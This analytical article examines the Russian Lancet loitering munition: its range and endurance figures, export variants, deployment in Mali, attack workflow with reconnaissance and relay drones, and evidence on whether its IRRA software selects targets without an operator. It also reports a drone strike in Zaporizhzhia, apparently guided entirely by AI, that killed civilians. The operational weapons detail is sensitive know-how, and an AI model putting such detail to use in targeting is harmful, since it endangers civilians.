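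At 110 km/h, a 70 km flight takes 38 minutes, almost the whole 40-minute endurance of the original Lancet-3. The crew also had to launch from behind its own lines. If the launch site was 10 km back, the flight covered 75 to 80 km and would have taken 41 to 44 minutes in still air, longer than the original Lancet-3 could fly. A drone with an hour's endurance could make the flight with about 15 minutes to spare. The strike is therefore fairly good evidence that ZALA had increased endurance by then. It is not conclusive, because a 20 km/h tailwind would have cut even an 80 km flight to 37 minutes, and a parked jet at a known airfield takes little time to find.

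The export figures are lower. When Rosoboronexport took the system abroad in 2024, Novichkov gave ranges of 40 km for the 51E and 25 km for the 52E. ZALA's page about the November 2025 Dubai Airshow raised them to 45 and 35 km. Mandal's April 2026 report gives the same increased ranges for the thermal-imaging versions, the 51E-IR and 52E-IR. Novichkov also lists these longer ranges for the versions without the new camera, so the camera is not the reason for the increase.

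The published ranges differ largely because they measure different distances. Novichkov measures range from the launch area. Army Recognition describes targets 10 to 45 km "behind the frontline", but a 51E launched from 10 km behind the front can reach only 35 km beyond it. Army Technology gives the export system a range of 70 to 80 km from the line of engagement, which conflicts with ZALA's own figures and may instead describe Russian use in Ukraine. Ukrainska Pravda gives a range of up to 100 km, "and sometimes further", when other drones relay signals between the operator and the munition.

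At its estimated cruising speed of 90 to 110 km/h, the 51E could cover 75 to 92 km in its 50 minutes of flight, so the battery does not limit it to the advertised 45 km. Flying 45 km takes 25 to 30 minutes, which leaves 20 to 25 minutes to search for a target. ZALA lists a 50 km data link range for the accompanying reconnaissance drone, so the distance at which an export customer can keep control may explain the advertised range. At the same speed, the 52E would take 19 to 23 of its 30 minutes to fly 35 km, leaving only 7 to 11 minutes to search.

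A relay aircraft extends the Lancet's signal range but not its battery life. Even with an hour's endurance, a Lancet flying at 110 km/h would reach a target 100 km away with about five minutes left. Strikes at that distance are theoretically possible, but unless newer batteries last longer than the published figures, the crew must already know the target's position.

ZALA's claim about endurance is harder to accept. TASS's *Lancet-E munitions' flight endurance doubled* (2025) reports that flight time had doubled, to 50 minutes for the 51E, while Novichkov writes "nearly doubled" and gives 30 minutes for the 52E. The earlier versions would then have flown for only about 25 and 15 minutes. At 110 km/h, that is just enough to cover their advertised 40 and 25 km, leaving at most about three minutes for loitering. It is also far less than the 40 minutes advertised for the Lancet-3 in 2019 or the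 hour reported for the 51 in 2023. Either the first export models were much weaker than the Russian ones, or ZALA exaggerated the increase.

Debris found in Kyiv in 2026 has renewed questions about the Lancet's range, because the city is well over 100 km from any territory Russia holds. Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukrainian intelligence agency reveals inner components of Russian Lancet and Scalpel drones* (2026) reports that military intelligence identified a drone shot down over the capital on 16 March as a Lancet and thought this might point to an upgrade. But UNN also reported the view of Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian radio expert known as "Flash", that Russia had sent 40 Lancets to Kyiv as an information operation. The wreckage shows that a Lancet reached the city, but not where the flight began or whether another aircraft carried the munition part of the way.

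### Lancet-E and the disposable launcher

Rosoboronexport first presented the export system, Lancet-E, at the Army 2024 exhibition in August 2024 and took it to Baku the following month. The system consists of the Z-16E reconnaissance drone, the 51E and 52E munitions, a catapult and a ground control station. The drone finds a target and sends its position to the station, and the crew chooses a munition based on the target's type and distance.

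ZALA says it has since demonstrated the system in more than ten countries, but it has named no buyer. www1.ru (2026) reports that Russia authorised deliveries abroad only in early 2026, well over a year after the sales campaign began. Demand from Russian forces is a likely reason for the delay, since the head of Rosoboronexport said in November 2023 that it was why the Lancet was not being exported.

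In 2026 ZALA also presented a single-use launcher for the 51E. TASS's *ZALA presents newest Lancet-E launcher at UMEX 2026 exhibition* (2026) reports the company's claim that one person can set it up and fire in less than a minute. ZALA also says the launcher has passed combat testing and entered mass production. The crew can leave the empty launcher behind instead of dismantling a catapult while the enemy looks for the launch site. But, as Army Recognition points out, every munition needs its own launcher, which adds to what an army must buy and transport.

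### Mali and the new sightings of 2026

In June 2026 the Lancet appeared in a third war, when Lenta.ru's *Российский «Ланцет» впервые применили в Африке* (2026) reported its first use in Mali by Africa Corps, the Russian defence ministry's force there, citing footage that ZALA had highlighted on its Telegram channel. Confirmation from outside Russia came in November, when Lewis (2026) reported for Reuters, in *Russia’s Africa Corps deploys new drone in Mali as strikes increase*, that Conflict Insights Group, an American research organisation, had identified at least 10 strikes since April in which a Lancet was used with a ZALA surveillance drone. At least one had almost certainly targeted a vehicle carrying civilians.

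Recorded air strikes in Mali more than doubled after April, to nearly 16 a week, and deaths from them rose from just under 25 a week to more than 60. On present evidence, the Lancet accounts for only a little of this increase. The 10 identified Lancet strikes are about 2% of the more than 450 strikes that this rate implies from late April to mid-November, though the true number of Lancet strikes is surely higher. The group's director called the campaign "a sales pitch for suicide drones", but the drones were not sold to Mali. Military Africa's *Africa Corps runs Mali’s long-range drone war with Russian systems* (2026) reports that Africa Corps operates the drones it has supplied, under its agreement with the Malian government.

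Two other drones reported in 2026 may or may not be part of the Lancet's development. In July, Lenta.ru's *ВС России получили новую модификацию «Ланцета»* (2026) relayed a Telegram channel's report of a new modification with a different antenna but no change in payload or range. On 21 October, Beskrestnov published pictures of an unfamiliar Russian drone that looked like a Lancet but had a petrol engine. Militarnyi's *Russians Begin Using Unknown Drone With a Gasoline Engine* (2026) said its name and specifications were unknown.

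Lenta.ru called the drone a "petrol Lancet" in the headline of *В зоне СВО заметили бензиновый «Ланцет»* (2026), but wrote in the text only that it resembled one. In *ВСУ заметили над Украиной новый российский дрон с ДВС*, an article for the Russian government newspaper Rossiyskaya Gazeta, Ульянов (2026) notes that every earlier Lancet had an electric motor. Petrol stores far more energy for its weight than batteries, so such a drone could fly much farther or carry a heavier warhead.

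ZALA could build one, since its Italmas already has an internal combustion engine. But crossed wings don't identify the maker, because the Vostok design bureau's Scalpel has the same kind. The Scalpel is a similar but cheaper-looking drone that Ukrainians call the Lancet's "younger brother".

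## Guidance and the division of work between operator and munition

In 2019 Kalashnikov announced three guidance systems for the Lancet, which UAS Vision's *New Loitering Munition from ZALA Aero* (2019) lists as coordinate, optoelectronic and combined. Air Recognition listed the same three when the Defence Ministry agreed its requirements in August 2021.

Guidance by coordinates sends the munition to a position entered by the crew, which suits stationary targets such as a building or a parked aircraft. Electro-optical guidance uses the image from the onboard camera, and either a person or software can steer. Kalashnikov did not explain the combined mode. It most likely uses coordinates to fly to the target area and the camera for the search and the dive, which is roughly how later accounts describe the Lancet in use.

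### A typical attack

A Lancet attack usually starts with a separate reconnaissance drone. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, an April 2026 report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how this drone sends video to a ground station, where the crew picks a target and works out its coordinates. The station then sends the coordinates and selected images to the Lancet, either before launch or before the final approach. According to Faragasso, Ukrainian officials also observed that Lancet strikes came while Russian reconnaissance drones were operating.

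A crew of two usually launches the munition and pilots it to the area in real time, according to Grey Dynamics' *Lancet 3*. The operator finds the target in the camera feed and directs the dive. A reconnaissance drone films the result.

The weak point is the radio link. As the munition descends, hills, buildings and eventually the curve of the earth can block the signal, so the operator is most likely to lose the picture in the last seconds. A relay aircraft overhead can keep a line of sight to both the operator and the munition. Миронов (2026), in *В ВС РФ рассказали о связке дронов ZALA и "Ланцет"*, quotes a senior Russian drone operator with the call sign Кэтл ("Kettle"), who said that a ZALA drone hovers over the target and relays the signal while the Lancet approaches. ("Hovers" probably means "circles", because ZALA's usual reconnaissance drones have fixed wings.) Kettle said the crew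 had guided the Lancet "literally to the ground". In August 2026, seven years after ZALA first advertised independent attacks, at least one crew was still using a relay drone to keep an operator connected until impact.

### Four meanings of "autonomous"

Writers on the Lancet use "autonomous" for at least four different abilities: flying a route unaided, following a target that a person has chosen, finishing an attack after losing the link to the operator, and choosing a target without a person. The argument over autonomous weapons is mostly about the last of these. Few people object to flying a route unaided, which hobby aircraft can also do.

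| What the munition does alone | What a person still does | Claims made for the Lancet |
|---|---|---|
| Flies a route | Chooses the target and directs the attack | No need for satellite navigation (2019); new navigation systems (November 2026) |
| Follows a target | Chooses the target and can call off the attack | Target lock (2023); automatic guidance (August 2025); strike near Kharkiv (June 2026) |
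| Finishes after losing the link | Chooses the target | IRRA system (June 2026) |
| Chooses the target | Launches the munition, and perhaps sets categories of target | Independent search and attack (2019); Izdeliye 53 (2023); recognition of targets (2025 and 2026) |

Recognising an object is only part of choosing a target. Software can mark ten vehicles on a screen and leave a person to decide which of them, if any, to attack. This section groups the claims about recognition with target choice because that is the closest category, but most of them are not claims that the software makes the decision.

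Following a target under an operator's supervision also differs from finishing the attack without a link. An operator who sees a bus pull up beside the target can turn the munition away only while the link holds.

### Flying without satellites

In 2019 ZALA Aero wrote that the Lancet "does not need any satellite navigation" because it could work out its position from various sources and objects. Recovered Lancets nevertheless contained a satellite receiver. Faragasso reports that Ukrainian military intelligence identified a receiver that could use the American, European, Russian and Chinese systems.

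The receiver shows that the designers thought satellite navigation worth having, and it suggests that ZALA's claim describes a fallback. It doesn't quite refute the claim, since a drone can carry a device it doesn't need, and an operator with a working video link can also navigate by roads and rivers. No one has published a test in which a Lancet flew a long route without satellites or a pilot.

In November 2026, ZALA presented an onboard computing platform named Arsenal. Lenta.ru's *Дроны ZALA ударят по цели без спутниковой навигации* (2026) reports ZALA's statement that Arsenal includes alternative navigation systems, which let a drone find its position by day or night without satellites. Announcing this as new is odd if the Lancet could already do it in 2019. ZALA may have had its reconnaissance drones in mind, since it says the platform works with all its aircraft. The announcement gives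 no example of a Lancet using it in combat.

### Target lock and the Nvidia processor

From autumn 2023, Russian strike videos often showed the operator's screen with a box around the target and the words "target locked". The box could move with the target. Breaking Defense's *The revolution that wasn’t*, an analysis from early 2024, reports the journalist David Hambling's view that some kind of object-recognition software must have been running, but that a viewer can't tell whether it was steering the munition or just highlighting the target for the operator steering it.

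Hambling wrote on 14 February 2024 that none of the Lancet videos from about the previous two weeks seemed to show the box, and concluded that ZALA had released the software too early and withdrawn it. Three specialists, Stacie Pettyjohn, Samuel Bendett and Alexander Kott, found this plausible or probable, though Kott doubted that independent confirmation could exist. LostArmour's totals for that winter imply about 47 published strikes in an average fortnight, so chance is a poor explanation if the box had been common before. But whoever published the videos could have hidden the display, in which case its disappearance would not show whether the software had been withdrawn.

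The wreckage of a Lancet that Ukrainians took apart in March 2023 contained a small Nvidia computer that can run image-recognition software. This makes target lock technically credible and weakens Breaking Defense's argument that the Lancet had little room for a capable computer. But the computer's presence doesn't show what the software did, because the same hardware can help an operator spot a tank, keep the camera on it or, in principle, identify it without the operator.

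Faragasso states in the report's summary that the processor enables the drone to seek and track objects autonomously, "alone or in groups". The detailed discussion is more cautious, describing a computer that designers could program to identify potential targets and pass them to a ground operator. For attacks in groups, the report cites Hambling's article about a new "swarming" version, but that version was the Izdeliye 53, not the Lancet-3 in the wreckage.

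Physical evidence of autonomous targeting is stronger for the V2U, another Russian attack drone, than for the Lancet, which has both a computer and a link to its operator. CSIS reports that Ukrainian specialists found a capable computer in intercepted V2Us but none of the communications equipment an operator would need to control them. Without that equipment, nobody could choose the drone's targets during flight.

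By August 2025, ZALA was again advertising target lock, or something like it. www1.ru (2025) reported the company's claim that targeting now happened in "fully automatic mode", then explained that the operator points to an object and the Lancet holds it. By this description, the Lancet follows a target that the operator has chosen.

The Defence Ministry described a strike of the same kind in June 2026. According to the Russian military television channel Zvezda, an operator from the 45th artillery brigade on a "free hunt", a search with no assigned target, found a Ukrainian armoured car in Kharkiv region. The operator followed it, reporting its route and possible destinations, and then an AI system locked on. The ministry put the car's speed at more than 130 km/h. A Lancet with the advertised top speed of 110 km/h could not have kept up in level flight, so the ministry's figure is too high,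 newer Lancets are faster, or another drone followed the car. In any of these cases, a person found the car and decided to pursue it.

### Claims that the munition chooses

In its 2019 launch text, Kalashnikov called the Lancet "capable of autonomously finding and hitting a target". An autonomous munition could still keep a video link until impact to confirm the result, a purpose the launch text mentions. But Kalashnikov also advertised the link as a way to control the last stage of flight, so it may have meant to offer both autonomous and operator-controlled attack. The Idlib footage showed no independent search, and Pettyjohn, writing for the Center for a New American Security in February 2024, still called the claims of autonomous identification and attack "unverified".

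The boldest claim concerned the Izdeliye 53. Army Recognition wrote in July 2023 that one munition could detect armoured vehicles and share the information with the others, which would then select targets from pre-set categories. A person would choose a category of target, such as tanks, and the munitions would select which tanks to hit, or identify which objects were tanks, without human input. However, the article relies on a tweet about the same television report that used animation to show the flight. Nobody outside Russia has confirmed that the munitions exchanged data or divided targets among themselves.

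ZALA presented an updated Lancet-E at the IDEX exhibition in February 2025. Novichkov reported that it could recognise "military and civilian targets", and that AI in the munitions automatically searched for and identified priority targets. The reconnaissance drone and both munitions also had thermal cameras, which form an image from heat that the operator or the software can use at night. Thermal imaging aids electro-optical guidance but does not make a weapon more autonomous.

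Rosoboronexport, the exporter, later gave a narrower description. In April 2026 its representative told Mandal that thermal imaging was the new option for the munitions, and that the AI detection and tracking was on the Z-16E reconnaissance drone. This makes sense, since the reconnaissance drone spends the longest looking for targets and has the most use for software that finds them. It also keeps the crew involved between detection and attack.

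ZALA has published no error rate for telling military from civilian vehicles. Even a low rate would matter on a road where most vehicles are civilian. Suppose that 5 of every 100 vehicles are military and the software classifies 95% of each kind correctly. It would mark about five military vehicles and about five civilian ones as military, so half its marks would be wrong. A person who checks each mark could catch many of these errors, which a munition acting on the marks alone would miss.

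### IRRA

ZALA gave its fullest account of the division of work at the Fleet-2026 naval show in June 2026. IRRA, its guidance and recognition system, marks potential targets. Once the operator confirms one, the system locks on and follows it. If the link breaks, the munition can still complete the attack. Lenta.ru, which took the statement from TASS, quotes all these steps. *Zala*, Балакирев's report on the same statement for the state news service Vesti, omits the confirmation and says the Lancet can finish an attack "without human involvement". That is accurate for the end of the attack, but readers could easily think it describes the whole attack.

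By ZALA's account, a person therefore still helps choose the target. But the company also advertises shorter reaction times and less work for the crew, and an operator given two seconds to accept a target the software has marked might do little more than agree with it. ZALA has not said how long operators take to decide or how often they reject a marked target.

This account fits an interview, cited by CSIS, in which a Lancet operator described switching on a feature called "Ira" in the final approach. The operator said it "takes over and does the job", even against fast armoured vehicles. CSIS traced the name to IRRA, software that ZALA has also sold for civilian drones, where it is used to find faults in energy infrastructure, the edges of floods and hotspots in fires. On those drones, the software marks what it finds and sends a report to the ground, where a person decides what to do.

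Later claims about IRRA add less than their headlines suggest. In August 2026 the Telegram channel Voyennaya Khronika studied a strike video from Russia's 42nd Motor Rifle Division and suggested, as quoted by Lenta.ru, that the drone gathers several parameters of a target and then classifies it as suitable to strike. The channel said it was assuming this from the detection range and "indirect signs", but Lenta.ru's headline presented it as a known ability. Three days later Lenta.ru relayed ZALA's claim that IRRA can identify vehicles hidden among trees from the parts that remain visible. ZALA said the Lancet's operators had decided to concentrate on moving and camouflaged targets that month.

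ZALA claims slightly more autonomy for Arsenal, the platform from November, saying it can search for, classify and track objects on its own. The company also says the system displays their speed, size, direction and distance on a screen, which implies that a person is expected to watch it.

### Have Lancets chosen targets unaided?

There are two arguments that Lancets have attacked without an operator's confirmation. The first is that they may already be able to. They have carried a suitable computer since at least early 2023, and ZALA says IRRA already finds and marks targets, so omitting the confirmation might be more a matter of policy than of new equipment. The second is that there is a motive, since a munition that needs no operator can attack where radio links fail.

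Russia has shown it is willing to use such weapons. CSIS judges that it has likely fielded a fully autonomous system, the V2U, and has kept developing it despite civilian casualties. On 6 July 2026 a drone controlled by an experimental AI system struck a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, according to a New York Times investigation summarised in Meduza's *NYT* (2026). The strike killed a 19-year-old student and two men aged 41 and 48.

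That drone was not a Lancet. Kramer's investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), identifies the recovered aircraft as a Molniya, a cheap drone first built in volunteers' workshops. Semafor's *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. If they are right, no earlier Lancet strike killed anyone in that way. Whether these deaths were the first is open to question, though, because CSIS had already linked civilian casualties to the V2U in April.

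The direct evidence suggests that people choose the Lancet's targets. CSIS concludes that operators and ground stations share the work of detecting, checking and deciding, while the munition mainly carries out the attack. ZALA had credited Lancets with hitting fast Ukrainian naval drones, but the Ukrainian specialists CSIS interviewed doubted that the munition had even steered itself in that case. They thought the flight path in the footage looked like that of a munition under a person's control to the end. Defence Blog's *Ukraine raises concerns over AI-powered “Lancet” drone* reports that the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express had reached a similar view, taking "AI-powered" to mean image processing and tracking that still depend on an operator.

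The way crews use the Lancet also gives them less reason to let it choose its own target. They send a fairly expensive munition after a target that a reconnaissance drone has usually already found, often with a relay overhead to maintain the link, so someone is already watching the target. Autonomous target selection is much more useful for cheap drones sent out in large numbers without an accompanying aircraft.

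Lancets have probably followed targets by themselves, and may have finished attacks after losing the link to the operator, but there is no good evidence that one has chosen its own target. Such a choice would be hard to detect from outside, because aerial footage of a Lancet hitting a vehicle after its link has failed looks the same whether an operator confirmed that vehicle a minute earlier or the software picked it.
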